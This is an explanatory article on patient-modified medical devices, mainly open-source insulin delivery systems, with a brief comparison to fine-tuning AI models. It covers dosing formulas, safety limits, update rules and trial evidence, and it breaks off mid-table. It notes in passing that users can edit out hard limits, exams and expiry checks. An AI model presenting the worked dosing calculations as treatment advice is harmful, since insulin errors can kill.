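# What DIY medical devices teach about AI systems modified by their users

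## Who modifies medical devices, and what do they change?

A do-it-yourself (DIY) medical device is one that a patient or caregiver has built or altered without the approval of a regulator or the manufacturer. Some people with diabetes control their insulin pumps with software they install themselves. Some wheelchair users access the electronics of their chairs, and some hearing-aid wearers adjust the sound with software meant for audiologists. The DIY diabetes movement has had all four things that Wexler (2022), in *Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine*, suggests such movements need: patients frustrated with their care, a fast way to exchange information, a therapy they cannot get, and a version of it that is fairly easy to make or obtain.

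### Insulin, pumps and sensors

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin, the hormone that lets tissues take up glucose from the blood. People with the condition must take insulin for life, and the right amount changes with meals, exercise, illness and sleep. Insulin can't be withdrawn once it is under the skin, and a large overdose drives glucose down within hours. Because the brain runs mainly on glucose, the person may become confused, have a seizure, lose consciousness or die. With too little insulin, the body burns fat instead of glucose and releases acidic ketones into the blood. These build up, typically over a day or so, into diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill within days if untreated.

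Severe hypoglycemia, meaning glucose so low that the person needs someone else's help, is not rare, even among people with good equipment. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021) asked Americans who were just starting on a home-built system about the three months before they started. Of the 545 who answered, 97 reported at least one episode.

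The standard treatment is several injections a day, guided by finger-prick blood tests. An insulin pump replaces the injections by delivering insulin through a small tube under the skin, at a low background (basal) rate around the clock and in larger doses (boluses) at meals. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) replaces most of the finger-pricks with a worn sensor that estimates glucose every few minutes from the fluid around the cells and sends the readings to a display. With only a pump and a CGM, the wearer still has to calculate doses and makes dozens of dosing decisions a day. O'Donnell and Quigley (2026), in *Transformations in Diabetes Care*, stress that every one of these decisions carries the risk of taking too much insulin.

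In automated insulin delivery (AID), a program does much of the work of dosing insulin by adjusting a pump based on readings from a glucose sensor. Several companies now sell AID systems. In open-source AID, the program's code is public, and the user builds and installs it without a regulator's approval.

### From Nightscout to Trio

The movement began with the parents of a four-year-old boy with newly diagnosed diabetes. They started using a continuous glucose monitor (CGM) in February 2013 and found that no product on the market would show them his readings while he was at school. *A Patient-Designed Do-It-Yourself Mobile Technology System for Diabetes* (Lee, Hirschfeld and Wedding, 2016) describes how the father, a programmer named John Costik, wrote code that sent the readings through a smartphone to the internet, and announced it on Twitter. Other programmers with diabetes in the family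 got in touch, and together they published the code under the name Nightscout. Costik explains in ASweetLife's *CGM in the Cloud* that the only way to reach more people "without waiting years, was to make it open source." A Facebook group for users grew from about 40 members to more than 15,000 in the United States within 18 months.

Although Nightscout delivered no insulin, its published code carried the warning "Highly experimental. Not intended for therapy. Use at your own risk." Lee and colleagues saw that this warning might not be enough, because the first users were largely programmers and engineers who knew where the system could fail, but later users were not.

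The slogan #WeAreNotWaiting also dates from 2013. It expressed frustration with slow product development and regulatory approval, according to *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2022). Under that slogan, Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, Lewis's partner Scott Leibrand and other volunteers went further and let a program dose the insulin. O'Donnell and Quigley date this to 2013 and Wexler to 2014; the project became public as OpenAPS in 2015. The program ran on a hobbyist's minicomputer, such as a Raspberry Pi, and communicated with the pump through a radio stick.

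Smartphone versions came soon after. Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and others developed Loop, an iPhone app with its own algorithm, in 2015. AndroidAPS put the OpenAPS algorithm on Android phones, and iAPS later brought it to the iPhone. Trio, the newest of the five main systems, began with a dispute about safety. According to O'Donnell and Quigley, some iAPS users thought its lead developer was releasing updates without enough testing or review by others, so around 50 volunteers copied part of the code and started again under stricter rules. O'Donnell, who belongs to the movement, and Quigley read the episode as proof that the movement can regulate itself. One could as easily read it as a warning, since the users who objected were already using the software to dose insulin. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) note in *Fully closed-loop systems* that the first home-built systems were running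 years before any company sold an equivalent.

Users keep the commercial glucose sensor and insulin pump and add a phone program that reads the sensor, forecasts glucose and temporarily raises or lowers the pump's basal rate. The pump must accept remote commands. Loop at first depended on old Medtronic pumps that accepted unsecured ones, and in April 2019 it added support for the Omnipod, a tubeless pump that sticks to the skin. Both needed a RileyLink, a small box that translates between the phone's Bluetooth and the pump's radio.

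People don't have to be programmers to build an open-source automated insulin delivery (AID) system. Downs (2025), in *The Clinician's Guide to Understanding Open-Source AID Systems*, tells diabetes educators that users follow step-by-step instructions to load software that others have written. Users must still build their own copy and keep it up to date, usually with help from volunteers online.

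### How many users, and why they build

Nobody knows how many people use open-source automated insulin delivery (AID). The firmest number is a minimum from OpenAPS, which had counted 3,262 people by March 26, 2024. All of them had reported themselves on a web form, and OpenAPS says the true total is probably larger. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (2026) still relies on that count.

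Higher figures come from sales. Lum and colleagues reported that Loop had up to 9,000 users in February 2020. Their source was Jeremy Lucas, founder of the site that supplies the RileyLink, who had looked at its order history. Orders can overstate the number of users, because some buyers want a spare or give up, or understate it, because people whose pumps need no RileyLink never order one. A 2023 manuscript by Samuel, Khan and colleagues, *Open Source Artificial Pancreas Systems are safe and effective when supported in-clinic*, gives 30,000 users and credits "Lucas 2022", presumably the same supplier. By then a newer Omnipod could connect to the phone directly, so RileyLink orders had become a worse guide. Downs writes of "tens of thousands" and gives no basis. It seems safe to say that there are more than 10,000 users, and a few tens of thousands is likely.

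The people researchers have studied are an unusual group. In the Loop study, 70% of those who gave an income lived in households earning $100,000 a year or more, and 86% had a bachelor's degree or higher (for children, the figure refers to a parent). Wexler cites a survey of AID users in which 45% had a professional background in science or medicine. Many of the people who receive the insulin did not build the system themselves. Of the 558 participants in the Loop study, 236 were under 14.

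People modify their devices for overlapping reasons. The first was to get data that manufacturers showed only on their own displays. Price is another, depending on where people live. Samuel and colleagues report that in British Columbia, public insurance covered the pump and sensor their patients used for open-source AID, after a deductible, but only part of the cost of the commercial systems. Some users have no commercial option. *Initiation of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Artificial Pancreas System Improves Glycemic Control* reports that as of January 2026 none of the main commercial systems was on sale in China, and that AndroidAPS was the most widely used system there.

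Others build their own systems because they want a feature that no company offers. Commercial systems work best when the wearer tells the system about each meal, but Lal and colleagues describe people who have set up the OpenAPS algorithm to work without this information. No manufacturer had clearance for that when the paper was written.

### Wheelchairs and hearing aids

People who modify wheelchairs complain mostly about locked features. The volunteer project roll2own publishes technical descriptions and free software for the Alber e-motion M25, a motorised wheel that adds power when the user pushes. Its members say they worked out how the wheel communicates because manufacturers hide documentation and reserve maintenance tools for dealers. The official apps also don't show the raw sensor data or let owners change every setting. The members worry that the manufacturer will drop an app,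 and say a working wheelchair "shouldn't become a paperweight" if that happens. The project warns readers that they may void their warranty. Other users modify their wheelchairs because they face long waits for authorised repairs.

Hearing aid wearers usually complain of delay and poor fit. An audiologist sets the amplification for each wearer in a quiet room, using the manufacturer's fitting software, but the wearer lives with barking dogs and boiling kettles. Robert Mandara, a hearing aid wearer who argued for self-programming on the British deaf news site *The Limping Chicken* in 2013, compared this to buying a television that only the salesman may adjust, with a three-hour round trip to the showroom each time. Mandara wanted to save the money and time spent on each visit, to try out features and switch them off the same day, and to stop describing sounds to someone who could not hear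 them. The article distinguishes settings that affect the sound, which could damage a wearer's hearing, from harmless ones comparable to a ringtone. Mandara and roll2own are both advocates, and neither says how many people do the same.

### Four acts under one name

"Hacking" and "DIY" cover four acts that put different people at risk, and arguments about safety often slide from one to another.

Repair restores a device to its original specification. If a wheelchair user correctly replaces a dead battery with an identical one, the chair works as its maker designed it to. The other three acts involve modification, which changes what the device does.

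Changing settings means entering values that the device already accepts. Pump wearers do this as part of ordinary treatment, for example when they set how much insulin the pump gives per gram of carbohydrate. Hearing-aid wearers first have to get the audiologist's fitting software. Changing settings can still cause harm. Fitting software has to serve people with both mild and profound hearing loss, so it allows amplification that would damage some wearers' hearing. An audiologist normally guards against this, and people who program their own hearing aids lose that safeguard.

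Replacing the control program is a bigger change. In open-source automated insulin delivery (AID), the pump follows a program that its manufacturer did not write and never tested with the pump.

Supplying a modified device to others moves the risk to people who did not modify it and may not understand it. The law can treat this differently from building a device for oneself. *Open source automated insulin delivery* (Oliver, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) summarises a July 2018 review for the German Diabetes Association, which concluded that assembling an open-source AID system is not a crime in Germany, but that anyone who builds one and passes it to another patient is liable to prosecution. The review also found that the manufacturers of the pump and sensor are not liable, because the builder has used their products against their intended purpose.

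This is why the movement's developers publish code and leave each user to compile it. A user who follows their instructions and wears the result has made an own-use modification, which is a change someone makes to a device that they use themselves and do not supply to anyone else.

In practice, however, the person who modifies a device is not always the person who uses it. A parent who builds a system for a five-year-old chooses a risk that the child will bear. At the clinic in British Columbia, staff build the apps, install them and distribute the updates, and by late 2022 they had started 248 patients on them. The patients sign a consent form and a waiver, but they have not modified anything themselves and are using an unapproved device that somebody else supplied.

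### Models that users can change

AI models raise a similar problem, and describing it requires three terms. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set them through training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs on a huge set of examples come close to the desired ones. Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights by training it further on new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own letters so that the model drafts new ones in the house style. An open-weight model has weights that anybody can download and change. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers can fine-tune the model only if the developer offers that as a service, on its own terms.

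The four acts have rough counterparts in AI systems. Typing an instruction to a chatbot is close to changing a setting. Fine-tuning is closer to replacing the control program, but a programmer can read the OpenAPS code line by line and can learn almost nothing about what a fine-tuned model will do by reading its weights. Posting the altered weights online for others to download corresponds to supply. People also modify robots and the driving systems of cars, where a faulty change can injure someone directly.

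An adult who builds and wears an insulin system takes on most of the risk, because the insulin goes into their own body. Other people still have a stake, including the doctor who keeps treating them and the regulator, which in the United States issued a public warning in 2019 after one user's overdose. A badly tuned power wheelchair can also hit a passer-by, a modified car can endanger other road users who never agreed to the risk, and a fine-tuned model can harm someone who has never heard of the person who changed it.

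## How does a home-built insulin system limit the harm it can do?

An insulin dose can't be undone, so the people who write dosing programs try to limit how much can go wrong before someone notices. Some of their safeguards are in the dose calculations or the pump, and others are requirements that a new user has to meet.

The easiest program to understand is oref0, short for OpenAPS Reference Design Zero. It uses the calculations that pump users already do by hand, and OpenAPS says the program's core fits on a postcard. AndroidAPS and iAPS run later versions of it.

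### One five-minute cycle

A new sensor reading arrives about every five minutes. The program then checks the pump's recent deliveries and calculates the insulin on board (IOB), the insulin in the body that has not finished acting. It counts boluses and any basal insulin above the normal rate, and subtracts any basal insulin it has withheld.

It also needs the insulin sensitivity factor (ISF), which is how far one unit lowers this person's glucose. The user enters that number, normally the one agreed with their diabetes team. The rest is three lines:

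> eventual glucose = current glucose − (ISF × IOB)
>
> insulin needed = (eventual glucose − target) ÷ ISF
>
> temporary pump rate = normal rate + (2 × insulin needed)

The 2 is there because the program spreads the correction over 30 minutes, while pump rates are per hour. If the eventual glucose is below the target, the insulin needed comes out negative and the program lowers the rate, to zero if necessary. After sending the command, it queries the pump again to check that the new rate has taken effect. *How OpenAPS works*, a page in an alternative guide to AndroidAPS, describes the aim as keeping the eventual glucose always equal to the target.

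Two rules override the calculation. When the trend contradicts the forecast, for example when glucose is rising but is forecast to end up below target, the program cancels any temporary rate and waits. When glucose is already well below the target range (by default, 30 mg/dL below it) and not rising, the program stops the insulin, which is called low glucose suspend.

The result then has to fit under two limits. One is on the pump rate, which can't exceed the lowest of these:

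- the maximum temporary rate set on the pump
- three times the highest rate in the user's daily schedule
- four times the rate scheduled for the current hour.

iAPS's *OpenAPS Main Settings* keeps the same default multipliers and gives the example of a user called Bill, whose scheduled rate is 1 unit per hour at 7 am and peaks at 2 in the evening. Three times the peak is 6 and four times the current rate is 4, so at 7 am Bill's program can go no higher than 4 units per hour.

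The other limit is on active insulin. In oref0, it restricts how much insulin the program can add on top of the user's own boluses, and it starts at zero. A new user's system can therefore cut insulin when it predicts low blood sugar, and later replace what it withheld, but it can't treat high blood sugar until the user raises the limit.

Oref0 also never gives a bolus. Pumps limit the size of a single bolus but, according to OpenAPS, generally don't limit how often boluses can be given, so a program stuck repeating the command could deliver a lethal amount. Repeating a command for a temporary rate only makes that rate last a little longer. Avoiding boluses makes treatment slower, and the user still has to bolus for meals.

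### Loop's longer forecast

Oref0 in its basic form predicts a single glucose value, while Loop predicts a glucose curve for the next several hours and uses the curve's shape to set doses. The curve combines four effects, according to LoopKit's *Glucose Prediction*.

The first effect in Loop's prediction is insulin, which Loop models as acting over six hours. The second is food. The user enters the carbohydrates and a guess at how long they will take to absorb. Loop initially assumes slower absorption than the guess implies, because giving too little insulin for a long meal is safer than giving too much, then adjusts the rate based on glucose readings. The third effect, retrospective correction, compares what Loop would have predicted half an hour ago with what happened, and carries the error forward, fading it out over an hour. The last is momentum, the slope of the latest three readings,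 which Loop blends into the next 20 minutes of the prediction.

Loop uses the same dose formula as before, with the end of the curve as the eventual glucose. But according to LoopKit's *Automated Adjustments*, Loop sets the basal rate to zero if any part of the curve dips below a safety threshold the user has chosen, even if the curve ends high. This protects someone who has eaten a meal that digests slowly and whose insulin will act before the food does.

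More complex versions of OpenAPS also adjust for glucose that moves faster or slower than insulin alone would explain, so the two designs differ less than they once did. Both are still vulnerable to inaccurate sensor readings. For example, if Loop receives three false readings in a row, each higher than the last, its momentum term raises the glucose forecast further.

### A true reading of 180 and a false one of 280

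Suppose a user has a glucose target of 100 mg/dL, and each unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 40 mg/dL. One unit from the program's earlier adjustments is still active, and the user has set the limit on active insulin at 2 units. The normal rate is 1 unit per hour all day, so the rate cap is 3 units per hour, assuming the pump's own maximum is no lower.

The sensor correctly reads 180. The unit of insulin already active will bring glucose down to 140, which is 40 above target, so the program must add 1 more unit. Delivering it over half an hour means adding 2 units per hour, which brings the rate to 3 units per hour, and both limits just allow that.

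Now suppose the sensor reads 280 when true glucose is 100. The program predicts that glucose will fall to 240 and calculates that the person needs 3.5 more units, which would mean a rate of 8 units per hour. But the person needs less insulin, because the unit already active will lower their glucose from 100 to 60. Given the true reading, the program would have set the pump to zero.

| | Reading 180, correct | Reading 280, true glucose 100, no limits | Reading 280, true glucose 100, with limits |
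|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual glucose, as calculated | 140 | 240 | 240 |
| Insulin needed, as calculated | 1 unit | 3.5 units | 3.5 units |
| Temporary pump rate | 3 units/hour | 8 units/hour | 3 units/hour |
| Extra insulin if the rate runs for 30 minutes | 1 unit | 3.5 units | 1 unit |
| Where true glucose is heading without food | 100 | below zero | 20 |

The bottom row is a simple calculation that ignores the stored glucose the body releases as levels fall, so actual levels may not fall as far. But 20 mg/dL is well within the range of severe hypoglycemia, and "below zero" means the person could die without food or treatment.

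A single false glucose reading has very little effect. Five minutes at the capped rate adds about a sixth of a unit of insulin, enough to lower glucose by 7 mg/dL, compared with about 23 mg/dL without the cap. The system stops the extra insulin at the next correct reading.

Repeated false readings are worse, and they were behind the overdose that prompted the US regulator's 2019 warning. With the rate cap alone, the program adds a unit every half hour and has given 2.5 of the 3.5 units after an hour and a quarter. The limit on active insulin stops it after the first half hour, but by then the person's glucose is already heading for 20. The limit also applies only to insulin active at one time, so as some wears off, the false 280 makes the program give more until it reaches the limit again.

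Tightening the limits doesn't solve this. They already allow no more than the correct dose for a real 180, which needed the same extra unit that the false reading triggered. A limit strict enough to make the false reading harmless would also leave a real high untreated.

According to OpenAPS, oref0 can't deliver insulin faster than the user can counteract by eating fast-acting carbohydrates. This is mostly true in the example. If one unit covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, raising glucose from 20 back to 100 mg/dL takes 20 grams, roughly a small glass of juice. Without limits it would take 45 grams. But the user has to know that something is wrong, and the sensor's low alarm won't sound because the sensor is showing 280. A user who is awake may feel shaky and do a finger-prick test, but one who is asleep may not wake up in time to eat.

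### Small boluses, looser limits

The developers later gave up the rule against automatic boluses. Their newer algorithm, oref1, adds "supermicroboluses", small doses it can repeat every five minutes to deal with meals faster. To make this safe, OpenAPS has the program read the pump's full history, check the insulin reservoir before and after calculating, and confirm that no other bolus is under way. Before each dose, the program also sets the basal rate to zero for long enough that glucose should recover even if the meal stops absorbing. Each dose is at most a third of the insulin needed, so two controllers dosing at once would deliver at most two thirds.

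AndroidAPS (now called AAPS) has somewhat different rules. It limits each microbolus to the smallest of three amounts: half the insulin needed, the room left under the active-insulin limit, and (by default) 30 minutes' worth of basal insulin. For the person in the example, the last of these is the smallest, at half a unit. Two such doses, five minutes apart, deliver a whole unit, whereas an extra unit took half an hour at the capped rate.

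The active-insulin limit then has to provide most of the protection, but its suggested starting value is high. It equals an average meal bolus plus three times the highest basal rate, which comes to 8 units for someone who takes 5 with a typical meal. The false reading of 280 would never bring active insulin to that limit, because the program stops dosing at 4.5 active units, enough by its formula to lower 280 to 100. By then true glucose is on course to fall below zero.

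So much depends on detecting bad sensor data. AAPS switches to low glucose suspend when it detects duplicate readings, and it blocks the option to allow microboluses at all times with the first FreeStyle Libre, an older sensor that can repeat stale values indefinitely if it fails. *Clinical Safety Audit Report*, an unsigned review of the oref0 code, adds that the program turns microboluses off when the signal is very noisy or glucose jumps by more than 20%. That check would catch a jump from 100 to 280 but might miss a sensor that drifts upwards over an hour or two.

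### Which limits survive an edit?

A limit stays fixed if it is enforced by a part that the user's modification leaves unchanged. The clearest case is the pump's own maximum, because the pump ignores any command from the program for a higher temporary rate. Wearers can raise the maximum on the pump, but they can't do it by accident while rewriting the dosing program. The AAPS introduction for new users recommends setting both the maximum rate and the maximum bolus on the pump, and says the developers don't believe even a malicious hacker could get round them.

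The same guide tells people never to use a modified pump or sensor. Although the project replaces the manufacturer's dosing software, it relies on the pump's limits, and those are only dependable if the pump still works as its maker intended.

AAPS also has what its developers call hard limits. These depend on the type of patient the user selects:

| | Highest basal rate (units/hour) | Most active insulin, with microboluses (units) | Largest single bolus (units) |
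|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Teenager | 5 | 13 | 10 |
| Adult | 10 | 22 | 17 |
| Insulin-resistant adult | 12 | 30 | 25 |
| Pregnant | 25 | 70 | 60 |

These limits guard against slips, such as typing 20 for 2.0, and they rarely get in the way, because few users need more. But they aren't based on what is safe for a particular person. For the adult in the example, 22 active units would be enough to lower glucose by 880 mg/dL. They also aren't fixed limits in the sense used here, because the numbers are in the source code and anyone who builds the app can change them before building it. A parent could also select "adult" for a child without any programming.

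The multipliers of 3 and 4 are even weaker limits because users can change them in the ordinary settings, though AAPS advises against this unless they know what they are doing. Users can also change Loop's maximum rate and maximum bolus in the app's settings.

### When the commands stop

Both OpenAPS and Loop are built so that a lost connection, such as when a phone runs out of battery or Bluetooth drops, leaves the user with ordinary pump therapy. Loop sets each temporary insulin rate to last 30 minutes. If no new command arrives, the pump finishes the 30 minutes and then returns to the rate programmed for that time of day.

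This limits the harm from a badly timed failure. If the example user's phone dies just after setting the capped rate of 3 units per hour, the pump gives 1 extra unit, which lowers blood glucose by 40 mg/dL, and then returns to its scheduled rate. OpenAPS chooses each temporary rate so that if it runs to the end and the pump then resumes its schedule, the user should end up in range without further action.

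The fallback can be harmful if the last command was to stop the insulin, because that command also expires and the pump resumes its normal rate even if glucose is still low. This is one reason oref1 sets longer suspensions before it gives a microbolus. The normal rate may also be wrong for the day, for instance after a lot of exercise.

A user could rewrite the program to request longer temporary rates, but the pump would still end each one on time, so the fallback works even after most edits. However, it only protects the user when the program stops sending commands. If the program keeps sending bad commands every five minutes, the pump never reverts.

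### Building the app

AAPS isn't in Google's app store. Its developers say that, for legal reasons, each user has to build the app themselves. They describe using it as a medical experiment that people carry out on themselves at their own risk.

They also present building the app as a safety measure that keeps away people who would install it on a whim and gives everyone else a reason to read the manual. This is plausible, but building is a weak test of understanding. A person can follow the steps for compiling an app without learning anything about insulin, and both AAPS and Loop now offer a way to build through a web browser. Building is also a burden that users face again with each update. Several AAPS releases have first required a newer version of Android Studio, the program that many people use to compile the app.

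A user can't edit this requirement out, but someone else can build the app for them. The clinic in British Columbia already does this for its patients. T1Pal, a vendor, announced a March 2025 build of its own Loop app, which customers can find in TestFlight, Apple's channel for test versions. That suggests they don't have to compile it themselves.

Building the system also makes it easy for users to edit, since they already have the code. LoopKit's documentation covers customisations that users can add to their own copies, and LoopKit added two of them to the official version 3.10.0, released on January 10, 2026.

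### Earning automation in stages

AAPS tests users' understanding after they install the app. New users work through a series of objectives, described in AAPS's guide to completing them, and the app unlocks functions as they progress.

The third objective is a multiple-choice exam. Questions can have more than one right answer, and a wrong choice locks the question for an hour. The user then spends at least a week in "open loop", in which the app suggests changes to the basal rate and the user decides whether to make them. The user has to accept at least 20. The app starts adjusting the pump by itself only at objective 6, and for the first five days it may only reduce insulin or give back what it withheld. Objective 7 lets it correct high blood glucose. Objective 9, which lasts at least 28 days, adds microboluses. Reaching basic automation takes about six weeks, and the advanced stages take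 up to three months more, possibly longer.

Much of this time goes on checking the user's own settings, because the formula relies on them. Suppose each unit really lowers the glucose of the person in the example by 80 mg/dL, but they have entered 40 by mistake. At a correct reading of 180, the active unit will bring them to 100, so they need no more insulin. The program calculates that they need another unit, which would take them to 20. It would cut the basal rate when later readings showed glucose falling too fast, perhaps soon enough to prevent a dangerous low. But a week of approving suggestions by hand gives the user a fair chance of finding the error before the program can act on it.

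The stages take time, and some people feel they can't wait, particularly if they came to AAPS because of low blood sugar. Anyone who loses a phone without having saved the settings has to start again. Those who did save them can load the file on a new phone and keep their progress, and the same file would presumably let a second person skip the exam. The developers have also made exceptions, such as letting people who already used OpenAPS skip the objectives in version 2.5.0, in October 2019. A programmer can also remove the locks, because they are part of the app.

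Some experimental functions stay locked even after a user completes all the objectives. One of them, Auto ISF, adjusts the assumed insulin sensitivity as glucose changes and can allow microboluses up to five times the usual size limit. It works only in a development version with a special engineering mode turned on.

### When a version expires

After developers fix a fault, it remains dangerous on every phone that still runs the old code. Volunteers who publish code can't trace their users the way a commercial manufacturer can trace its customers, so AAPS checks how old its installed version is.

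The rule has changed. AAPS's *Release notes* as they stood around the end of 2024 gave users 60 days to install a new version. After that, the app fell back to low glucose suspend, and at 90 days it switched to open loop, in which it only made suggestions. The developers explained that they were still getting bug reports from very old versions.

Version 3.3.2.0, dated March 27, 2025, ended both periods. Under the current rule, described in AAPS's later release notes, each version has an expiry date. The app warns of it weekly at first and daily near the end, but only after noon, so as not to wake anyone. Once the date passes, the app switches to low glucose suspend and stays there. It does not expire while the phone is offline. A notice at the top of the same page still says expired versions switch to open loop, which seems to be left over from the old rule.

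The newer rule seems safer. An expired app can no longer treat high glucose, so the user has to, but it can still cut insulin overnight when glucose is falling. In open loop, it would only display a suggestion while the user slept.

Forced updates protect people from faults they have never heard of. One 2026 release corrected the calculation of carbohydrates still to be absorbed, in what the developers called a "dangerous edge case." But updates also take work and sometimes money. AAPS 3.4 requires Android 12, so the developers reissued earlier versions for owners of older phones, changing only the version check. Someone with an Android 7 phone can keep running version 2.6.2, from 2020, without any of the later fixes. Users can also avoid forced updates by keeping the phone offline or deleting the check before they build the app.

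### Who reads the code?

The code is public, and the developers hope that with enough readers, somebody will find a mistake before it hurts anyone.

The best time to limit harm is before the code is in use. *Proposed oref0 Meal Assist algorithm* warned that the new dosing method needed extensive testing and asked readers to describe situations it should handle, in plain English if they liked. Each situation could become an automated test, so a parent who knows what happens when a child stops eating halfway through dinner can contribute without writing any code. AAPS then tests changes in development versions, with volunteers willing to install fixes at short notice, before releasing them to everyone.

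Review can also continue after release. According to the unsigned audit, the code may stop counting insulin that is still active in people who absorb it slowly. The program would then give more, and glucose could go low hours later. A user with slow absorption could check the relevant lines of code today, which customers of a commercial system normally can't do.

But no one is obliged to check the code or answer for it. The licence on tmecklem's 2017 copy of *Determine Basal*, the file that calculates the dose, provides the software "as is", without any warranty. The iAPS users who left to start Trio believed that the iAPS developers' standards had slipped. Review also delays improvements that users are waiting for, and it covers only shared code. If a user changes one number in a private copy, nobody else will read the change before the pump acts on it.

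## What do studies show about the safety of home-built insulin systems?

Reading the code can reveal faults, but not how often people come to harm. For years, researchers had to rely mostly on users' own reports for that. In *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use*, Morrison, Chong and colleagues (2022) searched for everything published up to the end of 2021 and found 17 cohort studies, 12 case reports and no randomized trial. The case reports covered 20 people, including a half-marathon runner and ten women who used a system while pregnant. People tend to write up cases that go well. Six of the cohort studies named outside factors that might have affected their results, but none adjusted for them.

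Later, better studies mostly measure glucose, because sensors record it all day. The usual measure is time in range, the share of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and doctors generally aim for more than 70%. Researchers also report time below 54 mg/dL and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. Severe hypoglycemia and ketoacidosis are much rarer, so a study can find a clear gain in time in range and still be far too small to provide evidence about them.

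### Glucose control in the trials

The strongest evidence comes from CREATE, a randomized trial in New Zealand. In *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022) assigned 44 people to a version of AndroidAPS and 53 to a pump and glucose sensor without automation. About half the participants were children aged 7 to 15. All had used a pump for at least six months, according to MDedge's *‘DIY’ artificial pancreas systems found to be safe, effective* (2022), and few had used automated delivery before.

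By the last two weeks of the 24-week trial, time in range had risen from 61.2% to 71.2% with AndroidAPS and fallen from 57.7% to 54.5% without it. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis.

The control group then switched to open-source AID for another 24 weeks, while the others continued using it. Over the whole period, time in range was about 12 percentage points higher with AID than without it, and there was still no severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis. Most people changed to a different make of pump during the second phase and did equally well. Six people withdrew in that phase, three of them because of hardware problems.

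In *Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System in Adults*, Nanayakkara, Sharifi and colleagues reported a smaller crossover trial in which 20 adults each spent four weeks on AndroidAPS and four on an ordinary pump. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”*, report that time in range averaged 76.6% on AndroidAPS and 58.0% on the pump, with no serious adverse events. The ordinary pump came without a continuous glucose monitor, so the monitor, rather than the automation, may explain some of the gap.

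*Safety and glycemic outcomes of do-it-yourself AndroidAPS* (Gawrecki, Zozulinska-Ziolkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) reports a Polish trial that followed 12 people for 12 weeks, without a control group. Time in range rose from 68.0% to 79.3%, and time spent below 54 mg/dL didn't change significantly.

Commercial systems produce similar gains. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* (Nallicheri, Mahoney and colleagues, 2022) describes a six-month randomized trial of Control-IQ, the program in Tandem's pumps. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the control group. This is very close to the CREATE result. The two trials enrolled different people, so they don't prove that the systems are equally good, but the open-source program is unlikely to be much worse at controlling glucose.

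However, the trials tested the program more than the work of building and running it alone. In the Polish trial, the developers made a special version of the app, everyone had the same algorithm settings, and the phones were locked. The participants installed the app themselves, but with doctors and volunteers from the Nightscout community beside them. They spent two days in hospital when the program first took control of their pumps, and afterwards the medical team could watch their glucose readings live. There were no updates to install during the study.

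### The Loop cohort

Lum and colleagues studied Loop in conditions much closer to everyday use. The 558 people in the analysis, or their parents, got Loop working with the community's instructions, and the researchers didn't tell them how to use it or help them fix it. For six months, participants shared their data and answered weekly messages about serious events. Average time in range rose from 67% to 73%, and the improvement was visible on the first day.

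The change in severe hypoglycemia looks much larger. The rate fell from 181 events per 100 person-years before Loop to 18.7 while using it. (A person-year is one person followed for a year, or two people for six months each.) But the rate before Loop came from participants' unchecked memories of the previous three months. During Loop use, the researchers reviewed each report and counted it only if it fitted their definition, for example if the person had been too confused to treat themselves or had had a seizure. Lum and colleagues warn that this difference affects the comparison.

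A few people also account for most of the first rate. Participants recalled 247 episodes, and 29 people reported 162 of them, an average of more than five each in three months. Some of these may have been milder lows that would not have passed the later review. Counting people instead of episodes gives these 29 less influence. In the three months before starting Loop, 18% of participants recalled at least one severe episode, and in the first three months on it, 5% had a confirmed one. The share fell by about 70%, compared with 90% for the headline rates.

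Even 70% may be too high, because some people probably started using Loop after a bad few months and would have improved anyway. The weekly messages bias the figure in the other direction, because they should catch episodes that people would have forgotten three months later.

The glucose sensors, which don't depend on participants' memory, recorded a much smaller change. The median participant went from 0.8 to 0.7 lows a week, with a low defined as at least 15 minutes below 54 mg/dL. Most such lows never become severe, so severe episodes could have fallen by more, but a tenfold fall is hard to believe. Loop probably didn't make severe hypoglycemia more common in this group and may well have made it rarer, though nobody can say by how much.

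The 51 confirmed episodes happened to 35 people, and five of the episodes involved a seizure or loss of consciousness. Lum and colleagues attribute only one of the 51 to Loop. That count is somewhat uncertain, because it is difficult to know what would have happened without a program that adjusts insulin every few minutes. There were no confirmed cases of ketoacidosis, but a case counted only if the person spent a night in hospital.

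The rate of 18.7 is also higher than the rates in trials of commercial systems. Lum and colleagues suggest this may be because they asked about episodes more often, because no clinical team oversaw their participants, or because the participants were already at higher risk.

### Why did the trials have no severe episodes?

Much of the answer is that the trials were small. If episodes occur at random at a steady rate, and a study of a given size would have *m* of them on average, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*m*). When *m* is 3, that chance is about 5%. A study that sees no episodes can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have produced three or more on average. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

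> highest rate compatible with no events = 3 ÷ person-years observed

The Polish trial followed 12 people for 12 weeks, or about 2.8 person-years, and recorded no severe episodes. Dividing 3 by that total gives roughly 108 events per 100 person-years, so the result is compatible with any rate up to slightly more than one severe episode per user per year.

The table applies the same formula to the other trials, assuming that every participant stayed to the end. One of these trials, which led to the approval of Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first commercial AID system, also had no severe hypoglycemia.

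| Trial | People using AID | Person-years | Highest compatible rate, per 100 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover trial, 4 weeks on AndroidAPS | 20 | 1.5 | 195 |
| Polish trial, 12 weeks | 12 | 2.8 | 108 |
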